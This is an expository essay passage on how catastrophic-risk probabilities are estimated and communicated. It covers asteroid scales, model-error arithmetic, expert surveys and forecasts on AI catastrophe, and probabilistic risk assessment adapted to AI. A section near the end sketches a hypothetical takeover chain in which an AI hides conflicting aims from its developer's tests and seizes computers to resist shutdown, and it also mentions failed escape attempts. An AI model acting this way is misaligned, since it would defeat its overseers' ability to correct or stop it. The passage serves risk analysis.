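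The rise in the impact probability was less ominous than it looked. Suppose the asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it would fill 1% of the line. If new observations shortened the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth was still on it, the Earth would fill 3.1% of the line, although the asteroid's real path hadn't changed. If further observations shortened the line until the Earth was no longer on it, the probability would drop to almost zero.

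If astronomers' estimates are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will later fall to zero, and three will rise to 100%. The fall of 2024 YR4 to level 0 therefore doesn't show that the earlier rating was a mistake. The 3.1% estimate was correct but had very low resilience, and everyone involved knew that a few more nights of observations would change it.

Astronomers also use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid's impact probability with the ordinary danger from all asteroids over the same period:

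background probability ≈ 0.03 × E^(−0.8) × T

Here E is the collision's energy in megatons of TNT and T is the number of years until the possible impact. For 2024 YR4, E was about 8 and T about 7.8, which gives a background probability of about 4.4%. The asteroid's own impact probability peaked at 3.1%, so even then it was somewhat less likely to hit the Earth by 2032 than some other object of at least the same energy. This comparison helps readers judge a small probability in a way that a colour alone can't.

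Few other catastrophic risks can be estimated under such good conditions. Astronomers know the laws of motion, can repeat their measurements and had eight years to wait for better data. Someone estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic has none of these advantages, and repeated observations will not move the estimate to 0% or 100%.

### When the model itself may be wrong

When nobody can observe the event, analysts often rely on a theoretical argument that its probability is extremely small. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years, and that stars and planets had survived.

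In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the model gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is wrong and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The case where the model is sound adds about one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is wrong adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

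In the US military's matrix, for example, this would move a potentially fatal hazard from Improbable to Remote, and so raise its risk rating from Medium to Serious.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious error isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite retracted scientific papers and errors by highly capable experts. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the roughly 6 its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no part in the reaction.

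The result depends heavily on the probability of disaster if the argument fails, and that is usually the number for which we have the least evidence:

| Chance that the model is wrong | Chance of disaster if it is wrong | Total, if the model gives one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 11 in a billion |
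| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

An opponent of any new technology could make it look dangerous by putting a large number in the middle column, but a bad argument for safety doesn't make a machine unsafe. Ord and colleagues concluded that we learn little from a tiny figure in a safety argument until we also know how reliable the argument is. They did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

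Analysts can reduce the problem by finding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With the same 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if both fail, the possible error adds only one in a billion to the probability of disaster. Real arguments often share assumptions, though, so the gain is usually smaller.

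Model error matters much less for ordinary risks. If a model gives a 30% chance of a flood and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the overall probability must lie between 29.97% and 30.07%, however likely the flood is if the model is wrong. The formula makes a large difference only when the model's figure is much smaller than the chance that the model is wrong, as it is for risks in the lowest row of a matrix.

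### How researchers get their numbers

The formula still requires numbers, and for global catastrophes these come from very different sources. *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collects published estimates for events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It compares the methods behind those estimates by how rigorous they are, how well they handle uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources can use them, and how useful their results are for policy.

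Some researchers extrapolate from past events. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based their estimate on our species' survival for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1-in-14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. They concluded that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. But we can't use this record to estimate the risk from dangers that people have only recently created, such as nuclear weapons. Even a yearly chance of 1 in 14,000 is only about 0.04% over five years, so every value compatible with this evidence falls in the bottom row of the UK's Register.

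Other researchers break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities, adapt large scientific models, or ask experts individually or in structured groups. Beard and colleagues found no single best method. They mainly criticized researchers for repeatedly citing estimates from poor versions of a method when better versions were available. For example, a single scientist's guess in a popular book may circulate for years as if it were a finding. Recording how someone obtained an estimate would help, but a matrix cell has no room for that information.

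In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020), Seth Baum replied that better results generally take more effort. Asking an expert for a number takes a minute and building a good model takes months, but saving that time isn't worthwhile if someone will base a large decision on the answer. Baum also argued that researchers need to connect probability to severity more carefully. A nuclear war is more likely than an existential catastrophe caused by one, because civilisation might recover. If a war has a 10% chance of happening in a century and a 5% chance of causing a permanent collapse if it does, the existential risk is 0.5%. Past crises and false alarms give researchers at least some basis for estimating the 10%, but they have almost no history to draw on for the 5%.

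Baum's other point is more practical and, I think, stronger. People don't always need the probability to make a decision. If a government can remove a danger cheaply and with no other losses, it should do so whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. Estimating the probability is worthwhile when the answer would change what someone does, for instance when two expensive programmes compete for the same budget.

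### A colour scale for global risks

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, tried to give every global risk a colour, as the Torino scale does for asteroids. An assessor picks one of six colours based on the event's probability over the next century, where an estimate exists, and can then adjust the colour for severity and other factors. Each colour implies a level of effort to prevent the event.

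They rated asteroids green; natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow; synthetic biology, nanotechnology and full-scale nuclear war orange; and artificial intelligence red.

A century suits dangers that build up slowly better than the Register's five years, and the colours are easy to explain to a minister. The adjustments are a weakness, because two assessors who agree on a probability can still choose different colours. Turchin and Denkenberger used colours partly because probabilities for these risks are ambiguous, but an assessor still needs some idea of the probability to choose between yellow and orange.

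The colours also don't show how much each rating depends on judgment. Astronomers can support the green rating for asteroids with crater counts and sky surveys, and a new survey could change it for reasons anyone can check. The orange rating for nanotechnology depends mostly on what its assessors believe about machines nobody has built. If another team rated it yellow, we would have no comparable data to determine which team was closer.

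## Can experts give a probability for an AI catastrophe?

Many people who work on AI already give a probability for an AI catastrophe. In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% probability of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) quotes both in *The problem with P(doom)* and wonders what a sensible estimate would look like.

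If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years is about a 5% chance over five. The UK's National Risk Register would score that 4 out of 5 for likelihood, the same as a pandemic. AI belongs among a government's most urgent risks if the figure is sound, but plotting a guess on a matrix only makes it look like a measurement.

### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these probabilities. Their concern is partly legitimacy, because a government that restricts the release of AI models owes an explanation to the people who lose out. It can't provide one by citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% unless the forecaster can justify that number. They think a forecaster could justify an estimate only from past frequencies, a theory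 or personal judgment.

Estimating a probability from frequencies requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. A car insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction through AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

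Theory lets scientists estimate the probability of a large asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it equals the brain's, but this method is much less reliable than the physics of asteroids and doesn't show whether people would lose control of the AI.

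That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Few people changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The highest quarter of AI experts gave 12% or more, at least 100 times the estimates of the lowest quarter of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

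A track record could in principle show whose judgment to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't do so here. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, while G never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, F and G differ on only 1% of questions, and only slightly on those, so luck hides the difference unless the number of questions is huge. If G's lowest forecast is ε, the number needed is roughly:

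1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score

With ε = 0.01, that is about 100 million forecasts for the first score and a trillion for the second. G could therefore overestimate one-in-a-million dangers by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing.

I think the objection about arithmetic goes too far, because the result depends on which questions we ask. Suppose we ask 1,000 independent questions about events that each have a true probability of 0.1%. F expects one event and G expects ten. If G were right, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only about 1%, so a few hundred to a thousand questions about rare events can expose an error that mixed questions would hide. The objection about reference classes still holds, though, because nobody has 1,000 independent questions about AI disasters, and skill at predicting small accidents might not carry over to extinction.

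Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives unsure forecasters a reason to raise their estimates, because it heavily penalizes ruling out something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons for underestimation because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That rule isn't neutral, since people who never agreed to bear the risk would also lose their freedom if the danger were real.

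They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. This is good advice where such policies exist. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares two probabilities that have no better foundation than the ones they reject.

### The forecasters' reply

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) calls understanding the risk and acting appropriately one of the most consequential challenges people face today. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe acts as if the probability were low, even if it refuses to name a number. If an adviser calls the risk "negligible", ministers may each take the word to mean something different. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Friedman, who led the research on rounding forecasts,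 as saying that the difference between a 5% and a 2% chance can have major implications for policy.

Forecasters also try to make the disagreement testable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people with opposing views worked together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They then looked for "cruxes", questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Institute describes the same approach, in which opponents agree beforehand on which results would change their views.

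Identifying a crux is more useful than exchanging numbers, but it may not bring the two sides together. Suppose both groups agree that some warning event is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If the event happens, each group should multiply its odds by ten. The sceptics would move from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned group from 20% to about 71%. The concerned group's probability would still be about 60 times the sceptics'.

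Harford argues that even an accurate forecast can be unhelpful. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form it would take. The company needed to know that the demand would be for laptops and games consoles. A single probability of doom may similarly not help a government choose between securing power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

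### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about separate dangers instead. The study, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

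The 24 risks ranged from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only those they considered within their expertise, so the number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five severity bands, which covered ten kinds of harm. Three of these kinds show how the bands work:

| Band | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
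|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2, Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

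Spreading points is better than choosing a cell in a matrix, because an expert can express uncertainty about severity. Experts did it twice for each risk. In the "business as usual" scenario, nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards, and in the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, governments and organisations take cost-effective measures. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

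| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The intervals show only how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed or how far all of them might be from the truth.

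Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10% and every risk stayed at 5% or more. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, says most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". But Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and 10% as a reference level, and they warn that small changes to the severity bands could move individual risks across that level.

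We also can't work out the chance of at least one catastrophe from these figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks in these figures all tended to happen together, it could be little more than 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

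### A million deaths or $100 billion

The University of Queensland's announcement (2026) described a chance of more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. An outcome needs to meet only one of these criteria to count as catastrophic, so it would be a serious mistake to read the result as the chance of mass deaths alone.

The Delphi study's thresholds of $100 billion and a million deaths work out to $100,000 per death. The UK's Register equates a death with between £1 million and £10 million, so the study's financial threshold is far easier to reach than its threshold for deaths. For example, a series of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion and kill nobody.

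The severity table doesn't specify whether losses in separate years should be added together. One expert wrote that even with pragmatic mitigations, it would be a struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Over five years, that comes to $100 billion, which counts as a catastrophe only if we add the years together. The table also has a gap between bands 4 and 5, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion could not assign it to either band. The researchers created the gap when they raised the top threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, having learned that some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

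Experts still gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations. One expert's reason was that data centres and large models would go on consuming energy and straining resources, which sounds more like a large cost than a million deaths within five years. Each expert gave a single figure for all ten kinds of harm, so nobody can separate the two afterwards.

### What a severity of 2.55 means

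To get the average severity, the researchers multiplied each band's number by its probability and added the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the study's data, gives this example:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Averaging the scores treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal, although each step in the financial column is roughly a hundredfold increase. Suppose an expert moves the five percentage points assigned to catastrophic harm to substantial harm, and another five from negligible to substantial. The distribution is now 15%, 30%, 40%, 15% and 0%, and the average is still 2.55, even though the expert has removed a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe were one of lives, that chance would mean at least 50,000 expected deaths.

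The study's ranking depends on the measure used. False information is among the five risks with the highest average severity, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals, is not among the five, although its chance of catastrophe was higher, at about 17%. Ranking risks by their chance of falling in the top severity band is better for someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes.

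The chart also plots the average against the chance of substantial or worse harm. It resembles a risk matrix, but its severity axis already includes likelihood, so moving points towards the worse bands usually moves a risk along both axes.

### Why another panel gave 0.3%

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same kinds of experts repeatedly over three years. In May and June 2026, its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Delphi experts' figure for dangerous capabilities alone was about 70 times LEAP's 2030 figure.

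| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or another serious harm | Over 10% of people die within five years |
| Causes | One category of AI risk at a time | AI in general |
| Policy | No new AI-specific safeguards, or pragmatic ones | Whatever the forecaster expects |
| Experts | Specialists in AI risk, rating their own areas | Computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers |
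| Combined by | Mean | Median |

The definitions differ most. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of one million deaths. The ten per cent definition does not count financial losses.

Another LEAP question helps explain the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, which is within the range of the Delphi results. This figure is rough because it combines two medians, and 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. Even so, the same panel gave 0.3% for one definition of catastrophe, and its answers imply about 16%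 for another, which suggests that most of the gap comes from the definitions.

The definitions probably don't explain the whole difference between the estimates. LEAP's 16% covers every way AI could cause the event, yet the Delphi experts gave several individual risks a higher probability. The Delphi sample may be part of the reason. The researchers invited 826 people through email and colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, especially about their own specialism.

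LEAP's panel is broader. Its *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also had 58 superforecasters, who were sometimes at least as worried as the experts. The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would happen by 2050.

Using the mean also raises the Delphi figures if a few experts are very worried. If eight people say 1% and two say 50%, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give the top band, so this effect could be large. Neither measure is always the better summary, but a reader who compares a mean with a median may wrongly conclude that one group of experts is more worried than another.

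A median also hides a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The forecasts also depend heavily on how fast AI improves:

| LEAP experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
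| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. The forecast for 2030 is more than 12 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

A study of a single, narrowly defined event avoids some of these problems. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At the higher rate, the chance over five years is about 7%. The Delphi experts gave 21% for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, even though their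 threshold for deaths was ten times as high. Their category also includes other weapons, but financial and social harms probably account for much of the 21%.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. It uses the four models that score highest on an index of general capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale each week. The published forecast is the median of the four models' probabilities.

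AIRO defines a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the population, so its results are roughly comparable with LEAP's:

| By | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, LEAP experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so three of the forecasts must have been at least 4.5%. With so few forecasts, a change in one can move the median noticeably. Less than two weeks after the launch forecasts, Harford reported a figure below 5% for 2050.

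The models also forecast smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. These thresholds equate one death with $2.2 million, which is more balanced than the Delphi study's pair, but the forecasts still don't cover deaths alone. The Institute also asks how the risk would change if AI improved faster. When each model assumed that the capability score in six months would be at the top quarter of its own forecast, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

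There is good evidence that AI models forecast ordinary events well. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points.

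That evidence doesn't extend to catastrophes, for the same reason that it doesn't with people. The four models' forecasts also aren't independent of one another or of human experts' forecasts, because the models come from two companies, presumably learned from much of the same text, and can look up what human experts have said. If they agree with LEAP, they may partly be repeating it. Their main advantage is that the Institute can put hundreds of carefully defined questions to them every week, which no human panel would tolerate.

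### Asking for very small probabilities

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's post on next steps for the tournament, people usually ignore a very unlikely event, as if its probability were zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. The Institute calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring something can disturb it. A survey about AI catastrophes may therefore raise the estimates it collects.

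Random error also pushes small estimates upwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect": estimates near zero have more room to be too high than too low. If the true probability is 0.1%, a careless guess can be several percentage points too high but at most 0.1 points too low. Averaging many such guesses doesn't remove the bias, which affects the mean more than the median.

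The answer format matters too. When the Institute surveyed members of the public, asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages changed their answers so much that its staff were surprised. Experts who already have a considered view are probably less sensitive to this. In the Delphi study's format, an expert who works in whole points can't give a catastrophe less than 1% without giving it zero, and the five labelled boxes may tempt people to put something in each. Someone with no idea how to choose between them might put 20 points in every box, which would mean a 20% chance of catastrophe. No comparison group answered in another format, so we can't tell how much this mattered.

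These effects mostly suggest that survey estimates are too high, but very low figures can also be wrong. AIRO's forecast for an AI catastrophe within 12 months was 0.01%. If there were a 1% chance that the reasoning behind that figure is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the formula from Ord and colleagues would raise the total to about 0.06%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can supply those two percentages, so forecasts that allow for unknown errors will always be guesses.

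Surveys should still produce more useful answers if they define a single kind of harm, ask some people for percentages and others for odds, and publish the full range of responses. The Institute has listed finding and validating better methods for low probabilities among its aims, which suggests that nobody has a proven one yet.

### What a track record could show

By the end of 2030, we will know whether the catastrophes in these forecasts have happened, but for the rarest ones we will still learn very little about which forecasts were accurate. Suppose we have equal confidence in one forecaster who says 0.3% and another who says 10%. If no catastrophe happens, our confidence in the first should rise from 50% to only about 53%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against the first forecaster, but under LEAP's definition it would also mean hundreds of millions of deaths.

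The Delphi forecasts are easier to check because they are so much higher. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, then on average at least 1.8 of them should cause one. If none did by 2030, that would count against the experts, though not decisively, because the risks are correlated. Someone would also have to decide whether each catastrophe had happened. It is possible to count a million deaths, but people could argue for years over whether there had been a "global loss of privacy", which is also in the top band.

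Short-term questions can show who understands the development of AI. Forecasters can try to predict the cost of cybercrime next year, or whether a government will block the release of a model, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that success at such questions is evidence of skill at similar ones. A forecaster's record can also show whether they are consistently too alarmed or too calm about events that cost $1 billion. This would be a good reason to trust some forecasters more than others about events that cost $10 billion, but a weaker reason to trust them more about an event that kills 800 million people.

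Harford thinks we may be able to learn about larger risks from the smaller losses we can observe. That works for asteroids because the same physics governs small and large ones. It may also work for some harms from AI, since a cyberattack that costs $100 billion could be much like one that costs $1 billion, but with more victims. It is harder to extrapolate to an AI system that permanently escapes human control. The smaller version would be a failed escape attempt, and forecasters can count those only if developers notice and report them.

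## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be built up from its steps?

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count, but developers can test some of the events that would have to come first, such as an AI system getting past a security control. Nuclear engineers use a similar method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to estimate the risk of a meltdown. They break the disaster into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

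An event tree starts from one event and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. Suppose a reactor's coolant pipe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking each year. The emergency pump fails in 1 of 100 breaks, and the containment building then leaks in 1 of 10 cases. Multiplying the three gives a one-in-a-million chance of a release each year. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the failures that could cause it. If the reactor has two such pumps that fail independently and needs only one, emergency cooling is lost only when both fail, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance. If it needs both, cooling is lost when either fails, and the chance is about 2%.

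Engineers can run a pump thousands of times to measure how often it fails, and they know most of the ways it can fail. Jackson and colleagues think the method needs major changes to work well for AI, because AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed.

### Four uncertain steps

Suppose an assessor thinks an AI catastrophe would take four steps:

1. Training gives a system aims that conflict with its developer's.
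2. The developer's tests miss this.
3. The system gains control of enough computers to keep running after the developer tries to shut it down.
4. People fail to contain it before many of them die.

The assessor can't narrow any step further than 5% to 50%, given that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the four gives very different answers across that range:

| Each step | All four steps | Likelihood in MIL-STD-882E | Risk level if catastrophic |
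|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 6 in a million | Remote | Serious |
| About 16% | About 0.06% | Remote | Serious |
| 50% | About 6% | Probable | High |

This assessor's tenfold uncertainty about each step has become a ten-thousandfold uncertainty about the catastrophe, so breaking the event into steps hasn't made the assessor any more certain. The concerned and sceptical groups who estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe directly differed by a factor of only about 170.

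The extremes are unlikely, though, because all four values would have to fall at the same end of their ranges. Analysts allow for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If the draws are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the products lie between about 0.007% and 0.6%. If all four values rise and fall together, perhaps because each depends on how capable the AI is, this 90% range widens to between 0.001% and 4%.

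With independent draws, the median total is 0.06% but the average is 0.15%, because a few high totals pull it up. On the military scale, using the average, which falls in the Occasional band, instead of the median raises a catastrophic risk from Serious to High.

The number of steps can also distort the estimate. If the assessor splits the same story into eight steps and gives each 50% out of habit, the total falls from 6% to 0.4%, although the danger has not changed. Finer steps should usually have higher conditional probabilities, which assessors can easily forget.

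### Networks for steps that share a cause

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events and conditions joined by arrows. An arrow from one item to another means that the second item's probability depends on the first. Each item has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of the items that point to it.

In the four-step example, we could add the system's capability to the network, with an arrow to every step. Suppose the system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each step has a 50% chance with a strong system and a 5% chance with a weak one. Averaging these chances first gives 27.5% per step and 0.6% for the whole chain. The network instead calculates the chain separately for each system and then averages the results, which gives 3.1%. This is about five times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the strong system.

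New evidence can also change the network's probabilities. If the first two steps happened, the chance that the system is strong would rise from 50% to 99%, and the chance of the remaining two steps would be about 25%.

A network can require many estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. The arrows also can't form a loop, so an ordinary network can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

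### A workbook for assessing an AI system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turned the engineers' method into a workbook. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says people still use established risk analysis comparatively little for the most advanced general-purpose AI.

The assessors first record which version of the system they are rating, what access they have to it and what safeguards they assume. They also choose a time period, such as one or five years. They then work through a list of the system's "aspects", which fall into four groups: what it can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what it is connected to, and which parts of society it could affect.

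They imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed and look for harms that become possible. They consider harm from both good and bad performance. For example, a system that plans well could help someone attack a power grid, and one that reasons badly could give the grid's operators disastrous advice.

Next, the assessors trace a path from the aspect to the harm. They work forwards, as in an event tree, and backwards from the harm to whatever it would require. They then estimate each step given the ones before it. For misuse, a simple version is:

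P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, given the ability) × P(harm, given misuse)

If hired testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that result is partial evidence about the probability of one step. The assessors still have to judge how closely the test resembled a real attack.

They place the result in bands instead of reporting an exact probability. The severity bands include these minimum figures:

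| Severity level | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2, Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3, Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4, Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5, Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6, Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

Unlike the military scale, this one separates a fatal accident from a global disaster. But it equates deaths with money inconsistently. Most levels equate a death with $10 million, while level 4 uses $1 million and level 6 uses $800,000.

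Likelihood levels 1 to 8 each cover a factor of ten, from 1 in 100 million up to certainty. Level 0 is for chances below 1 in a trillion, so a chance of 1 in a billion has no level.

A matrix then converts the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. These are four of its nine rows:

| Likelihood level | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (1% to 10%) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
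| 5 (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 (1 in a million to 1 in 100,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 (1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

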